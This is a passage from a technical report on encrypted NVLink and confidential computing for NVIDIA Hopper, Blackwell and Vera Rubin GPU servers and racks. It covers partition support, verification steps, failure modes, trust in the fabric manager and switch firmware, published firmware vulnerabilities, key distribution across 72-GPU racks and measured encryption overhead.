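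The two rules apply to different software. Users of version 1.0.0 of the container architecture must give either all eight GPUs to one CVM or one GPU to each CVM. The September 2026 fabric manager guide has no such restriction. It lists the two- and four-GPU partitions for Blackwell and also gives the encryption setting. Yin and Wang showed that the combination starts and runs, and they write that NVIDIA supports all four sizes. Operators who manage their own virtual machines can therefore use smaller partitions, at least technically.

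Official support is less certain. The fabric manager guide describes partitions for virtual machines in general, but includes no statement that NVIDIA has tested each size in confidential mode. Before selling two- or four-GPU confidential servers, a provider should get NVIDIA's confirmation for its exact GPU, firmware and driver. Container users should check the notes for the release they install, since 1.0.0 was the first general release and later releases may remove the restriction.

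Kubernetes SIGs' *Fabric Manager partitioning* describes an optional feature that activates partitions for GPUs, including those passed through to virtual machines. The feature could replace the operator's own scripts, but a smaller partition would still be unsupported under NVIDIA's container rules.

### Checking that the links are up and encrypted

Working links are not necessarily encrypted, so the customer needs to check both. All of these checks run inside the CVM:

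1. `nvidia-smi conf-compute -f` should print "CC status: ON", unlike in Protected PCIe mode.
2. `nvidia-smi conf-compute -mgm` prints the multi-GPU mode, which should be NVLink encryption (NVLE).
3. The fabric state in `nvidia-smi -q` should be completed and healthy.
4. `nvidia-smi topo -m` and `nvidia-smi topo -p2p n` should show NV18 and OK, as on Hopper.
5. A short NCCL test should run at NVLink speed.

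Only the second check concerns encryption, since NV18 also appears for plaintext links on Hopper. Once the customer has attested the CPU and the GPUs, the reported mode is fairly good evidence, because it comes from a driver inside the CVM that talks to each GPU over an encrypted session, so the host cannot simply change it. But the mode is still reported by the GPU itself, and confirming it independently would require recording the signals on the board.

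On Hopper servers, NVIDIA recommends running `nvswitch-audit` whenever a partition changes, to read the routing tables back from the switches. The tool does not support the B200 or B300, so operators of Blackwell servers lack this check.

### How failures show up

The most misleading failure occurs when NVLink is unavailable, because NCCL can fall back to TCP and the program continues with correct results and no error. Yin and Wang measured this path at about 10 MB/s. The 80-layer model from the earlier example exchanges 16 KB in each of its 160 all-reduces per token. At 10 MB/s, each all-reduce would take at least 1.6 milliseconds, adding at least a quarter of a second per token. An operator might easily mistake this for the normal slowdown from encryption.

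Outdated partition information is harder to recognise because the error appears in the guest but the cause is on the host. Yin and Wang encountered the problem through "FLA remap" validation errors, which concern the addresses GPUs use to reach each other's memory. They recommend checking the fabric's state before every CVM launch.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink is missing in a CVM with several GPUs | Driver older than 590, fabric manager not running, or partition not active | Update the driver, then check the service and activate the partition before starting the CVM |
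| "FLA remap" errors in the guest | Outdated partition information on the host | Stop the CVMs, restart the fabric manager and reset all GPUs |
| NCCL runs at about 10 MB/s | Fallback to TCP | Check the link status and the driver's NVLink settings |
| CUDA does not start in a single-GPU CVM | The driver is looking for an NVLink fabric that this partition lacks | Start the guest with `nvidia.NVreg_NvLinkDisable=1` |
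| The fabric manager does not start and `libnvidia-fmdrv.so.1` is missing | Fabric manager 2.0 or later without the driver package | Install the package, but keep the kernel modules blocked |
| Activation returns `FM_ST_NOT_SUPPORTED` | The fabric manager is not in shared mode | Set `FABRIC_MODE=1` and restart it |
| Activation returns `FM_ST_IN_USE` | The partition, or one of its GPUs, is already active | Deactivate the old partition or choose another |

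Restarting the fabric manager can disrupt every customer on the board. NVIDIA says that after an ordinary stop and start, recovering the lost fabric state requires resetting all the GPUs, which in CC mode also wipes their memory. Shared mode has a less disruptive method, in which running CVMs continue to exchange data while the fabric manager is down and the operator starts it again with the `--restart` option. The operator's software then has 60 seconds to send a list of the active partitions, or the fabric manager exits. This method cannot be used to change versions, so operators should schedule fabric manager upgrades for when no CVM is using the board.

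## What the fabric manager and switch firmware must be trusted with

The fabric manager determines which GPUs on a board can exchange data, and the NVSwitches apply its routes to every packet. Hopper customers run the fabric manager inside their own CVM but have to trust the switch firmware with plaintext. Blackwell customers normally let the operator run the fabric manager and rely on encryption to protect their data. That protection depends mainly on how the GPUs get their keys.

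### What the software controls

On Hopper, the fabric manager reads the board layout from topology files in its package. According to NVIDIA's fabric manager guide, these files do not apply to Blackwell. There, the software presumably discovers the layout by querying the switches, as InfiniBand software does. Links need training before use, which means adjusting both ends until they exchange data reliably. The fabric manager coordinated this on the first two generations of NVSwitch, but Hopper and Blackwell links train themselves.

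Most of the fabric manager's power comes from routing. Each switch holds a table that determines which port a packet leaves from. On Hopper, the fabric manager fills in these tables through a switch driver, while on Blackwell the subnet manager (NVLSM) does this. Activating a partition programs the switches to refuse access to GPUs outside it, and deactivating it removes the routes.

The switches keep their routes even when the fabric manager stops, so someone who writes to the routing tables once does not need to keep any program running. Checking that the genuine fabric manager is running now would not show who wrote the current tables.

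NVIDIA designed partitions for ordinary clouds, where guests might attack each other or the host. NVIDIA's guide therefore requires trusted software to control the switches. On a shared Blackwell board, that software runs under the host's control, and a confidential-computing customer does not trust the host.

Operators should also limit which programs can give the fabric manager commands. To activate a partition, a program connects by supplying an address and a timeout, and the connection settings in the guide have no field for a password or certificate. By default, the fabric manager communicates over the machine's internal network address, so presumably any program on that machine can connect. Operators can switch to a Unix socket, a file whose permissions limit access, and can run both management programs from an account without administrator rights. That account needs access to the device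 files for the ConnectX-7 bridge, which also need protection because a program that can open them could probably send management packets directly to the switches.

### What each generation exposes

The table assumes that on Blackwell only the GPUs hold keys.

| Power | Hopper switch firmware | Blackwell fabric manager and NVLSM on the host | Blackwell switch firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | Yes, in plaintext | No | Ciphertext only |
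| Alter data | Yes, without detection | No | Yes, but the receiving GPU rejects it |
| Misroute packets | Yes, but only to the customer's own GPUs | Yes, possibly to another tenant's GPU, which cannot decrypt them | Yes, with the same result |
| Replay old packets | Yes | No | It can resend them, but the receiver's count should expose them |
| Observe volume and timing | Yes | Probably, through switch counters | Yes |
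| Deny service | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hopper's fabric manager is not in the table because it runs in the customer's CVM. The customer still has to check that it is genuine, and the GPU and switch reports do not help with this. In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user compiled and loaded a modified NVIDIA kernel module, and verification still passed. The CPU's report can cover guest software, but only if the start-up image that the CPU measures also fixes the disk's contents. If an administrator installs the fabric manager later from a package server, the report normally won't cover it.

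On Hopper, then, confidentiality depends on the switch firmware and on the attestation that identifies it. Altered firmware would also need a way to get the data out of the server. One possible route is the SMBus, a slow management bus that lets the host query GPUs and switches without involving the guest. Even at 1 million bits per second, which is fast for such a bus, sending the 16 MB of activations from the earlier 1,000-token prompt would take a little over two minutes, and sending the 140 GB of weights from the training example would take about 13 days. A switch might also be able to write the data into the CVM's shared memory, where the operator could read it much sooner.

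Misrouting is less serious on Hopper. One customer has the whole board, and no NVLink connects it to another board, so a stray packet can only reach another of that customer's GPUs. It could corrupt a result but would not disclose anything.

On a shared Blackwell board, a wrong route could send data to another tenant's GPU. That GPU would lack the key, so the tag check would fail and the data would stay unreadable. However, the host can still monitor the traffic. Blackwell GPUs disable their performance counters in CC mode, but according to NVIDIA, monitoring software can still retrieve port counters from the switches. If these count data, as port counters on InfiniBand switches do, the operator can watch the activity on each link without access to any GPU.

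Replay protection is the least certain entry in the table, because NVIDIA has not described how NVLE detects old packets. Encryption alone does not guarantee that a receiver will reject them. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports, has warned of flaws in IDE, the link encryption in the PCIe standard. An attacker with low-level access to the link might craft packets that make the receiver accept stale or corrupted data. The standard was corrected, and manufacturers then had to apply the correction in firmware. IDE also uses AES-GCM, so the weakness was presumably in the rules around the cipher. NVLE could have a similar flaw that no outsider knows about.

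### Whether the host could add a GPU of its own

The protection on Blackwell fails if a GPU outside the customer's CVM receives a key. Suppose the host controls such a GPU, X, perhaps in a CVM that the operator itself rents. If two of the customer's GPUs, A and B, agree on a key over NVLink, the host could route their messages to X, which would agree on a separate key with each and read all the traffic between them. Every tag would be valid, so neither A nor B would report an error.

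Whether this works depends on how the GPUs verify each other:

| How A and B get their keys | Can the host insert X? |
|---|---|
| The driver in the CVM creates the keys and sends them to A and B over its encrypted sessions | No, provided the customer has attested A and B |
| A and B agree on a key over NVLink without checking identities | Yes |
| A and B each check that the other is a genuine NVIDIA GPU | Yes, because X can be genuine |
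| A and B each check the other against a list from the CVM | No |

The encryption keys have to depend on the GPUs belonging to the same confidential VM, because checking that the hardware is genuine is not enough. An attacker could be the tenant of a GPU that has a valid certificate and runs in confidential computing mode, and could still read whatever that GPU decrypted.

A source file in NVIDIA's open-source driver defines the packets that a guest's GPU exchanges with the fabric manager. In its reply, the fabric manager assigns the GPU a handle (an identifying number), a partition, a "clique" (roughly, a group of GPUs that can reach each other) and the address ranges at which other GPUs can reach its memory. On Blackwell, the host normally runs the fabric manager.

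The reply has no field for an encryption key or a signature. The "keys" in messages that set up multicast are request numbers, according to the file's comments. NVIDIA left 16 bytes of the reply for future use, too few for any common type of public key. These details suggest that the fabric manager does not distribute encryption keys and that a GPU cannot tell from the reply alone whether it is authentic. Later versions of the file may differ, because its copyright notice ends in 2024, before NVIDIA's drivers supported NVLE, and its rules allow new types of message.

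Other evidence suggests that the host cannot choose which devices get keys. Letting the host add a GPU would defeat the general rule in NVIDIA's introduction to Protected PCIe that data must stay encrypted until it reaches the destination GPU. The obvious way to distribute keys would also be over the encrypted sessions the driver already has with the customer's GPUs. This inference is reasonable, but NVIDIA has not confirmed it.

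An outside researcher could narrow the question down by running two CVMs with two GPUs each and using a modified NVLSM to send packets from a GPU in one CVM to a GPU in the other. The altered route would have to be in place before the first CVM starts, so that any key exchange over NVLink also takes it. If the link fails, the design probably checks which CVM each GPU belongs to. If the link comes up and reports encryption, the host can choose which GPUs share an encrypted link.

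Customers cannot detect a dishonest host by checking the health of their links. NVIDIA's *nvmlGpuFabricInfo_v3_t Struct Reference* lists what a guest can read: the IDs of its cluster and clique, the state of the GPU's registration with the fabric, and the fabric's health. The two IDs and the health data closely match fields in the fabric manager's reply, so the guest is probably reading values that the host supplied. These values are still useful for finding faults.

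The host also decides which GPUs to attach to the CVM. If the driver creates keys for every attached GPU, a GPU that the customer has not attested could receive them. The customer should therefore attest all eight GPUs and check that the reports come from eight different devices before sending any data.

### The gap that Yin and Wang found

A Blackwell tenant can verify the CPU's evidence for its CVM and the mode, ready state and signed report of each GPU. Yin and Wang point out that the tenant cannot verify the fabric manager's binary, its configuration or the routing tables in the switches. A tenant with a single GPU on PCIe depends on none of them. Yin and Wang do not describe an attack that uses the gap, but they say platforms should disclose it.

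The gap may affect only availability. In that case, the fabric manager resembles an internet provider whose routers carry encrypted web traffic. Users don't attest those routers, because a bad route can only send ciphertext to the wrong place or break the connection. The operator can already cut off a customer by shutting down the server, so controlling the routes adds little beyond the ability to see traffic volumes.

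But the gap could be a vulnerability if the host's configuration affects the encryption itself. NVIDIA requires the "symmetric" rail policy with NVLE, so at least one host setting matters to encrypted links, and the customer cannot check it. A wrong value may only stop the links from working. The identifiers that the fabric manager assigns are a more serious concern. If NVLE builds its IVs from them and several GPUs share a key, the host could make two GPUs use the same IV. There is no evidence that NVLE works this way, but its published description does not rule it out.

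The host might also swap the addresses of two GPUs in the same CVM. The wrong GPU would reject the data if each pair had its own key. But if all eight GPUs shared one key, it might accept the data unless the authentication tag also covered the destination, and the model would then compute a wrong result without reporting an error.

For confidentiality, the harmless explanation is more likely, because it requires only that NVIDIA followed its own rule and used the secure sessions it already had. But outsiders cannot inspect the design to confirm this, so a company that must prove its server's security to a customer or regulator would need a written statement from NVIDIA.

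### Proposed remedies

Yin and Wang propose moving the fabric manager into a service VM that tenants can attest. OpenNebula's *NVIDIA Fabric Manager (AF)* already uses a service VM on each host. If that VM were a confidential VM, the CPU could sign a report of the VM's software, and every tenant on the board could check it.

That report would identify the program but would not prove that the switches follow its instructions. The service VM sends them commands through a PCIe device, and the host might be able to alter those commands in transit. Because the routes persist without the service VM, the host could also stop it after the check, take over the ConnectX-7 bridge and rewrite the routing tables.

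Host software would also still choose the partitions. A genuine fabric manager should stop tenants' partitions from overlapping, but it cannot check whether each customer has been assigned the right GPUs.

Yin and Wang also propose signed routing state, which would provide evidence about the switches themselves. In one possible version, each switch would sign its current routing table and a nonce from the tenant. The tenant would then check that its GPUs can reach each other and nothing else. On older boards, `nvswitch-audit` already prints the necessary information as a grid of link counts. For a tenant with GPUs 1 and 2 on a Blackwell board, the grid should show 18 links between those two and none from either to the other six.

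The signature would have to come from the switch hardware, since the host could forge the output of an ordinary program. The host could also restore the correct table just before each check. To prevent this, the switch could count every change to the table and include the count in what it signs.

For the longer term, Yin and Wang suggest attestation in the style of TDISP, a PCIe standard that lets a CVM verify a device and lock its configuration before using it. Applying this to the ConnectX-7 bridge could protect the path between an attested service VM and the switches.

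A customer who takes the whole board may have a simpler option. In NVIDIA's passthrough model, a virtual machine with eight Blackwell GPUs also receives all four functions of the ConnectX-7 bridge and runs the fabric manager itself. Nertney also allows this but gives no instructions. Running the fabric manager would let the customer control its binary and configuration, much as on Hopper. The customer would still get no signed report from the switches, and the host might be able to interfere with commands on their way to the bridge.

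### Published vulnerabilities

Genuine firmware can pass attestation and still contain flaws. The most relevant published flaw affects the HGX management controller (HMC), a small computer on Hopper's GPU board. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025), someone with administrator access to the server's BMC could gain administrator access to the HMC, and might then run their own code, disclose information or tamper with data. GCVE (2025) lists HGX firmware versions from 1.3.0 to 1.5.0 as affected.

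Protected PCIe mode requires at least version 1.7.0, so a server that meets the requirement is outside the affected range. The customer cannot confirm this through attestation, because the twelve device reports cover the GPUs and switches but not the HMC. The flaw matters most if control of the HMC lets an attacker change the switch firmware. The switch's report should reveal replaced firmware, but it might not show changes made while the switch is running.

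The flaw scores 8.1 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, but Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Hopper HGX 8-GPU* (2025) rates it low. The ratings probably differ because the attack requires administrator access, which most companies give only to people they trust. Confidential computing, however, treats the administrator as the attacker. Recalculated as if the attack needed no special privileges, the score rises to 9.2, which is critical.

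Customers therefore need to interpret severity ratings before applying them to a confidential server. The table also includes a flaw in B300 boards reported in VPN Central's *Critical NVIDIA flaws hit Apex, Triton, NeMo, and Megatron-LM* (2026) and one in NVOS reported in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24185* (2026). The NVOS flaw does not affect an HGX board because NVOS is the operating system of some separate NVIDIA switch units, including those for GB300 racks.

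| Flaw | Where it is | Possible effect | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0114 | HMC on Hopper boards | Code execution, disclosure, tampering, denial of service | 8.1 | HGX firmware newer than 1.5.0 |
| CVE-2024-0141 | Firmware of Hopper GPUs | Denial of service by an administrator | Low | Patch available |
| CVE-2025-33242 | Microcontroller for the ConnectX-8 on B300 boards | Denial of service, tampering | Medium | B300 firmware 1.4 |
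| CVE-2026-24185 | Remote login in NVOS | Unauthorised access and higher privileges, if the default password is still in place | 7.1 | Newer NVOS release |

The two published lists of versions affected by the NVOS flaw disagree about 25.0.2.4438. Lutra Security includes it, while the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) lists only versions before 25.0.2.4438 and 25.0.2.6077. Anyone running 25.0.2.4438 should check NVIDIA's bulletin. NVIDIA had already fixed three other flaws in NVOS and the related system Cumulus Linux in February, according to its *Security Bulletin* (2026).

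NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced another update for the HMC and BMC in September 2025. heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* reports patches for ConnectX hardware and no known attacks at the time. The host manages Blackwell's switches through a ConnectX-7, so operators should include that chip in their firmware updates.

None of the four flaws in the table is in the fabric manager or NVSwitch firmware, but those components may still have flaws. Another NVIDIA bulletin covers privilege escalation and denial-of-service flaws in NVSwitch and two networking products. Operators searching for bulletins could confuse the fabric manager on HGX servers with Unified Fabric Manager, a different program that manages InfiniBand networks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) covers flaws in Unified Fabric Manager.

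## Encryption across a 72-GPU rack

NVIDIA's NVL72 racks put 72 GPUs in one NVLink domain, nine times as many as an HGX board. NVIDIA announced rack-wide NVLink encryption with its Rubin generation in January 2026, and in October it extended confidential computing to its older Blackwell racks. Nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of the encryption on either kind of rack.

### Whether Grace Blackwell racks support it

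The GB200 and GB300 NVL72 racks each combine 72 Blackwell GPUs with 36 of NVIDIA's Arm-based Grace CPUs. For most of 2026, NVIDIA and the server maker Supermicro advertised more confidential-computing support for these racks than NVIDIA's support documents listed. NVIDIA advertises "inline protection over NVLink" for Blackwell in its rack documentation, and Supermicro's promotional page *Secure AI* offers confidential VMs (CVMs) and containers on the GB300 NVL72. But the August 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur limits encrypted multi-GPU use to eight GPUs per CVM, and in mid-2026 NVIDIA still named only the HGX B200 and B300 for such use. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* list for confidential containers includes no NVL72 rack and no Arm CPU.

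The CPU is probably the main reason. Arm's counterpart to Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). According to the NVIDIA forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, Grace does not support it because NVIDIA fixed the CPU's design before Arm had finished CCA. Grace therefore cannot host a CVM the way Intel and AMD processors can. Supermicro names only Intel TDX and AMD SEV as the CPU protection, and a GB300 rack has neither. Ordinary virtual machines work on these racks, since NVIDIA lists the GB200 for GPU passthrough, but the CPU does not protect them from the host.

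Another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, seems to contradict this. A user who learned that NVIDIA's small desktop computer lacks confidential computing asked whether the same was true of all Grace Blackwell chips. The reply was that the limit is "specific to the GB10", the chip in that computer. It did not explain how a larger system could support confidential computing without a CVM.

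The likely explanation is Confidential Bare Metal, which NVIDIA launched on 21 October 2026. On a bare-metal server, the customer's operating system runs directly on the hardware, without a hypervisor from the provider. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese press report, NVIDIA extended its support to Grace Blackwell NVL72 on the same day. ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026) reports that Google Cloud will be among the first to offer rack-scale confidential computing on bare-metal machines, and gives the A4X Max, which uses the GB300 NVL72, as an example. Neither article rules out other modes on Grace racks, but bare metal is the only one of NVIDIA's three modes that does not obviously need a confidential VM.

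On bare metal, the customer also needs signed evidence of everything that has run since the machine was switched on, because a provider could secretly start a hypervisor first, run the customer's system on top of it and read everything in CPU memory. Sina mentions attestation, hardware isolation and access controls, but doesn't explain how they work on Grace. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes customers who "operate and verify the environment themselves" on dedicated infrastructure. It is unclear whether that infrastructure includes the rack's switches.

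The October reports do not specify that NVLink encryption covers all 72 GPUs in a Grace Blackwell rack. The term "rack scale" suggests that it does, but anyone buying a rack today should ask for a release note that names the rack, the driver and the number of GPUs.

### Vera Rubin NVL72

The successor rack has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that the Vera CPU, unlike Grace, has confidential computing features. VentureBeat says the rack encrypts every bus across the GPUs, the CPUs and NVLink. StorageReview calls it the first rack-scale platform with NVIDIA's confidential computing across the entire system, which implies that the Grace Blackwell racks lacked such system-wide coverage in January.

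NVIDIA now describes the rack as a "unified security domain" that covers the GPUs, the CPUs and the connections between them. It is unclear from this phrase whether a customer attests the rack as one unit or each part separately. The "every bus" claim also needs a supporting specification, because NVIDIA's earlier statement about encrypting all paths out of the GPU was too broad for Hopper.

The hardware has shipped. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reported production in June 2026. Patrizio (2026), in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*, reported on 1 October that CoreWeave's customers could use the rack, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026) carried Oracle's announcement later that month. However, a cloud that rents out the rack may not offer it in confidential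 mode. Tech Edition lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure and Nebius, but not Oracle, among the clouds adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, and does not specify which systems each will offer it on.

| System | CPU | Confidential computing over NVLink | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGX B200 and B300 | Intel or AMD | Up to eight GPUs in one CVM | NVIDIA's documentation, and outside tests by Asad and Grunseid and by Yin and Wang |
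| GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | Grace, without CCA | Announced in October 2026, probably for bare metal; number of GPUs not stated | NVIDIA's announcement only |
| HGX Rubin NVL8 | x86 (the Intel and AMD type) | Announced in October 2026 | NVIDIA's announcement only |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Vera, with confidential computing | 72 GPUs | NVIDIA's announcements and product pages only |

Performance claims for the rack also come only from NVIDIA. It promises "near-unencrypted performance" at rack scale, but the benchmark it published in mid-2026 ran on a single HGX B300. NVIDIA also cites a CoreWeave result of ten times the throughput per megawatt of a Grace Blackwell rack. That result compares two hardware generations and does not measure the performance overhead of encryption.

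### Trays, cables and switches

A GB200 NVL72 has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two Grace CPUs, and nine switch trays, each with two NVSwitch chips. Every GPU has one link to each of the 18 switch chips, so the rack has

72 × 18 = 1,296

links. A link needs two pairs of wires in each direction, which makes 5,184 pairs. They run through copper cables at the back of the rack and carry about 130 TB/s in total.

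NVLink traffic on an HGX board never leaves the board, but in the rack every NVLink packet passes through the cables, because even two GPUs on the same tray exchange data through switch trays. A compute tray's rear connectors carry all 72 links of its four GPUs. An attacker could conceivably insert a device between the tray and the cables without modifying a circuit board, which removes one of the three obstacles NVIDIA named for Hopper. The signals are still very hard to record, because each wire pair carries about 200 billion bits per second and passive copper at that speed leaves little margin for extra connectors. Even so, plaintext links would be harder to justify here than on an HGX board.

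A single altered switch chip matters less in a rack because it handles one eighteenth of each GPU's traffic, compared with half on an eight-GPU Blackwell board. This limits the harm from a fault or theft affecting one tray, but not from an operator who installs the same altered firmware on all nine trays.

Operators can also remove a switch tray from a running rack. Driver version 582.16, part of the 580 branch, added support for running at reduced bandwidth after one switch tray fails or is removed, according to NVIDIA's January release notes (NVIDIA, 2026). Each GPU would keep 16 of its 18 links, or 1.6 of its 1.8 TB/s. This is useful for repairs, but it also means that a job could keep running after someone has taken a tray out. A customer who cares about physical tampering should record the number of working links over time and ask about any drop.

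Encryption may also hide less in a rack when a model uses expert parallelism, because packet destinations can reveal more. In the earlier example with eight GPUs, an observer learned at most 6.6 bits per layer about a token's experts. If the same model had one expert on each of 32 GPUs, the destinations would reveal the exact selection, or 15.1 bits per layer. Over 24 layers, the upper limit rises from 159 bits to 363. Engineers wouldn't spread such a small model over 32 GPUs, but they do spread large models with hundreds of experts across a rack.

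### Eighteen operating systems in one NVLink domain

On an HGX server, one operating system and one GPU driver control all eight GPUs. In a rack, each compute tray normally boots its own operating system, which controls four GPUs. A job on all 72 GPUs therefore runs under 18 operating systems, which have to share GPU memory.

NVIDIA's IMEX service arranges this sharing. A program on one tray marks a block of GPU memory for export and gets a handle, which it sends over the ordinary network to a program on another tray. The second program calls its driver to map the block. The IMEX services on the two trays exchange the details needed, and a GPU on the second tray can then read and write the memory directly over NVLink. The operator controls the ordinary network, so in a confidential rack these messages also need encryption and authentication. IMEX has an option for both that the administrator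 must configure.

The path between CPU and GPU also changes. Grace connects to its GPUs over NVLink-C2C, a direct chip-to-chip link that runs at 900 GB/s, and Vera's link is twice as fast. By default, Linux on a GB200 can treat GPU memory as an additional region of system memory. The 580 driver introduced a mode in which the driver manages that memory instead, and NVIDIA recommends it for Kubernetes because memory totals can otherwise be too high. This mode is not a security feature, but it shows how closely the two memories are joined and why the PCIe firewall that protects an HGX GPU is not enough here. The GPU needs equivalent protection on NVLink-C2C whenever the customer does not trust the software on the CPU.

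Routes are harder for the customer to control in an NVL72 rack than on an HGX board. The rack's fabric manager is part of a controller called NMX-C, which runs on a switch tray under NVIDIA's NVOS operating system. A customer who rents a few of the 18 compute trays has no access to it, and one who rents them all gets control only if the provider also hands over the switch trays. In either case, the switch trays' management network needs protection, because someone who logged in to NVOS, for instance through the default-password flaw described earlier, could presumably change the routes.

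### Keys for 2,556 pairs of GPUs

With pairwise keys, a full rack needs 2,556, compared with 28 on an HGX board, and most of them join GPUs under different operating systems. Four GPUs on a tray make six pairs, so 18 trays contain

18 × 6 = 108

pairs. The other 2,448, or 96%, cross from one tray to another.

In a rack with one CVM per tray, no driver has sessions with the GPUs at both ends of a link between trays. This rules out the simplest safe way to distribute keys, in which a single driver sends them to every GPU. The CVMs must verify each other before sharing keys, or the operator could add its own CVM and receive keys for that CVM's GPUs.

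Suppose every CVM checked all the others directly. Each would examine one CPU report and four GPU reports from each of 17 neighbours, and the rack as a whole would perform

18 × 17 × 5 = 1,530

checks. A central verifier needs only 90, one for each report. NVIDIA has not published how Vera Rubin handles this, but the following arrangement would work:

1. The model's owner sends a fresh nonce to all 18 CVMs from its own machine.
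2. Each CVM creates a key pair and returns five reports. Its CPU report includes a fingerprint of the CVM's public key, which ties the key to that CVM.
3. The owner's machine verifies the 90 reports and checks that they come from 18 different CVMs and 72 different GPUs.
4. It signs a list of the members and their public keys, and sends the list to every CVM.
5. Each pair of CVMs opens a secure connection using the listed keys and agrees on 16 GPU keys, one for each combination of their GPUs. There are 153 pairs of CVMs, which accounts for all 2,448 keys between trays.
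6. Each driver creates the six keys within its own tray and loads 71 keys into every GPU.

If the operator chose the members of the list, the encryption would protect the data from everyone except the operator. The reports would not cover the switches, just as they don't on an eight-GPU Blackwell server.

When one tray fails and its CVM restarts, its four GPUs need new pairwise keys with the other 68 and with each other, which is 4 × 68 + 6 = 278 keys. If the rack used one group key instead, all 72 GPUs would have to replace it.

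Each GPU in the rack also needs more counters. With a separate count for each neighbour, link and direction, it needs 71 × 18 × 2 = 2,556. At 64 bits each, they take up about 20 KB, ten times as much as on an HGX board. Prepared pads would take up about 200 KB per GPU, or 14 MB in total, if the figures that Na and colleagues give for sixteen pads per partner and direction are extended to 72 GPUs.

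Scale helps in one way, because a GPU that divides its traffic evenly among 71 neighbours uses each key more slowly. At Blackwell's full speed, encrypting 2⁴⁸ blocks under one key would take about four days, compared with almost ten hours on an HGX board. Rubin's doubled bandwidth would cut the four days to about two.

Multicast becomes more valuable as the NVLink domain grows. Without it, a GPU that sends the same data to every other GPU has to transmit 71 copies in a 72-GPU rack, compared with seven in an eight-GPU server. Before planning a large job on Vera Rubin, a customer should find out whether NVIDIA blocks multicast there, as it does on eight-GPU Blackwell servers, and if not, whether the switches hold encryption keys.

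### Dividing the rack between customers

An operator can divide a rack into partitions, as on an HGX board. The natural boundary is the tray, because one operating system controls all four of its GPUs. Two customers could take nine trays each, and every GPU would keep all 18 of its links. Each customer would then need 630 pairwise keys, about a quarter of the number for a full rack.

The 580 driver branch has two partition modes for racks. In multi-tenancy mode, the default, a GPU needs a reset when the operator moves it to another partition. In trusted mode, GPUs can change partitions and resume work without a reset or a service restart. The operator selects the mode with the fabric manager setting `MNNVL_NVLINK_PARTITION_MODE` and must restart NMX-C for a change to take effect.

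NVIDIA's notes describe these modes for ordinary racks and do not mention encryption. In CC mode, however, a GPU already needs a reset before it will agree on session keys with a new driver. Assuming that rule carries over to racks, the two modes differ less for confidential customers:

| What changes | Multi-tenancy mode | Trusted mode |
|---|---|---|
| A GPU outside CC mode moves to another partition | Reset | No reset |
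| A GPU in CC mode passes to a different CVM | Reset | Reset, because the new driver needs new session keys |
| A GPU in CC mode stays in its CVM but changes partition | Reset, which also ends the driver's session with the GPU | The partition change needs no reset, but the encrypted links may |

Trusted mode is therefore most useful to a single customer with the whole rack who wants to resize jobs quickly. On a rack with several customers, the operator should keep the default. A reset clears whatever the previous customer left in GPU memory, and without CC mode, the trusted-mode procedure doesn't force the operator to perform one. Because the operator controls the setting, customers who share a rack should ask for the default in their contract and still rely on CC mode's own reset to protect their data.

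## What encryption costs on the link

In tests on Blackwell servers, large transfers between GPUs ran 11 to 18% slower with encrypted NVLink. Small transfers took about 11 microseconds longer, though most of that delay probably comes from submitting work to a GPU in confidential computing (CC) mode, not from the cipher. Two groups have published comparisons of confidential and ordinary operation on the same hardware, apparently the only ones as of early December 2026.

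### Transfers between two GPUs

Asad and Grunseid (and Daniyal Khan, in the paper's August 2026 listing) tested four B200s attached to the same CPU. They compared a confidential virtual machine whose GPUs were in CC mode with an ordinary one using the same GPUs and disks. The comparison therefore includes everything that CC mode and Intel TDX change, not only NVLink encryption.

| Test | CC off | CC on | Change |
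|---|---|---|---|
| Copy engine, reading | 764 GB/s | 673 GB/s | −12% |
| Copy engine, writing | 774 GB/s | 690 GB/s | −11% |
| Copy engine, both directions together | 1,539 GB/s | 1,368 GB/s | −11% |
| Compute units, reading | 782 GB/s | 641 GB/s | −18% |
| Compute units, writing | 716 GB/s | 585 GB/s | −18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all (every GPU sends different data to every other) | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
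| Short write, median time | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

The first five rows show the published bandwidths divided by 12, because the published figures are almost certainly totals of 12 measurements. The paper gives 9,170 and 8,070 GB/s for copy-engine reads, for example, but a B200 can send only 900 GB/s, so four sending at once could not exceed 3,600 GB/s. The paper does not name its benchmark tool, but the test names match those in NVIDIA's nvbandwidth. According to its documentation, nvbandwidth measures each pair of GPUs separately and prints the results in a grid. Four GPUs with three partners each give 12 results. In a sample run that NVIDIA published, the tool prints the grid's total on a line labelled "SUM". Dividing the published figures by 12 gives 65 to 87% of the link's rated speed, which is plausible for real transfers. The division does not change the percentage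 losses.

The difference between copy engines and compute units matters because most collectives use compute units. A program that copies whole blocks between GPUs should lose about 11%, and one whose compute units read and write another GPU's memory directly should lose about 18%. The paper does not explain the gap. Compute units may issue smaller requests, or they may be unable to keep enough requests in flight to make up for slightly higher latency. The 11% equals the overhead calculated earlier for a 16-byte tag on every 128 bytes of data, but that may be a coincidence.

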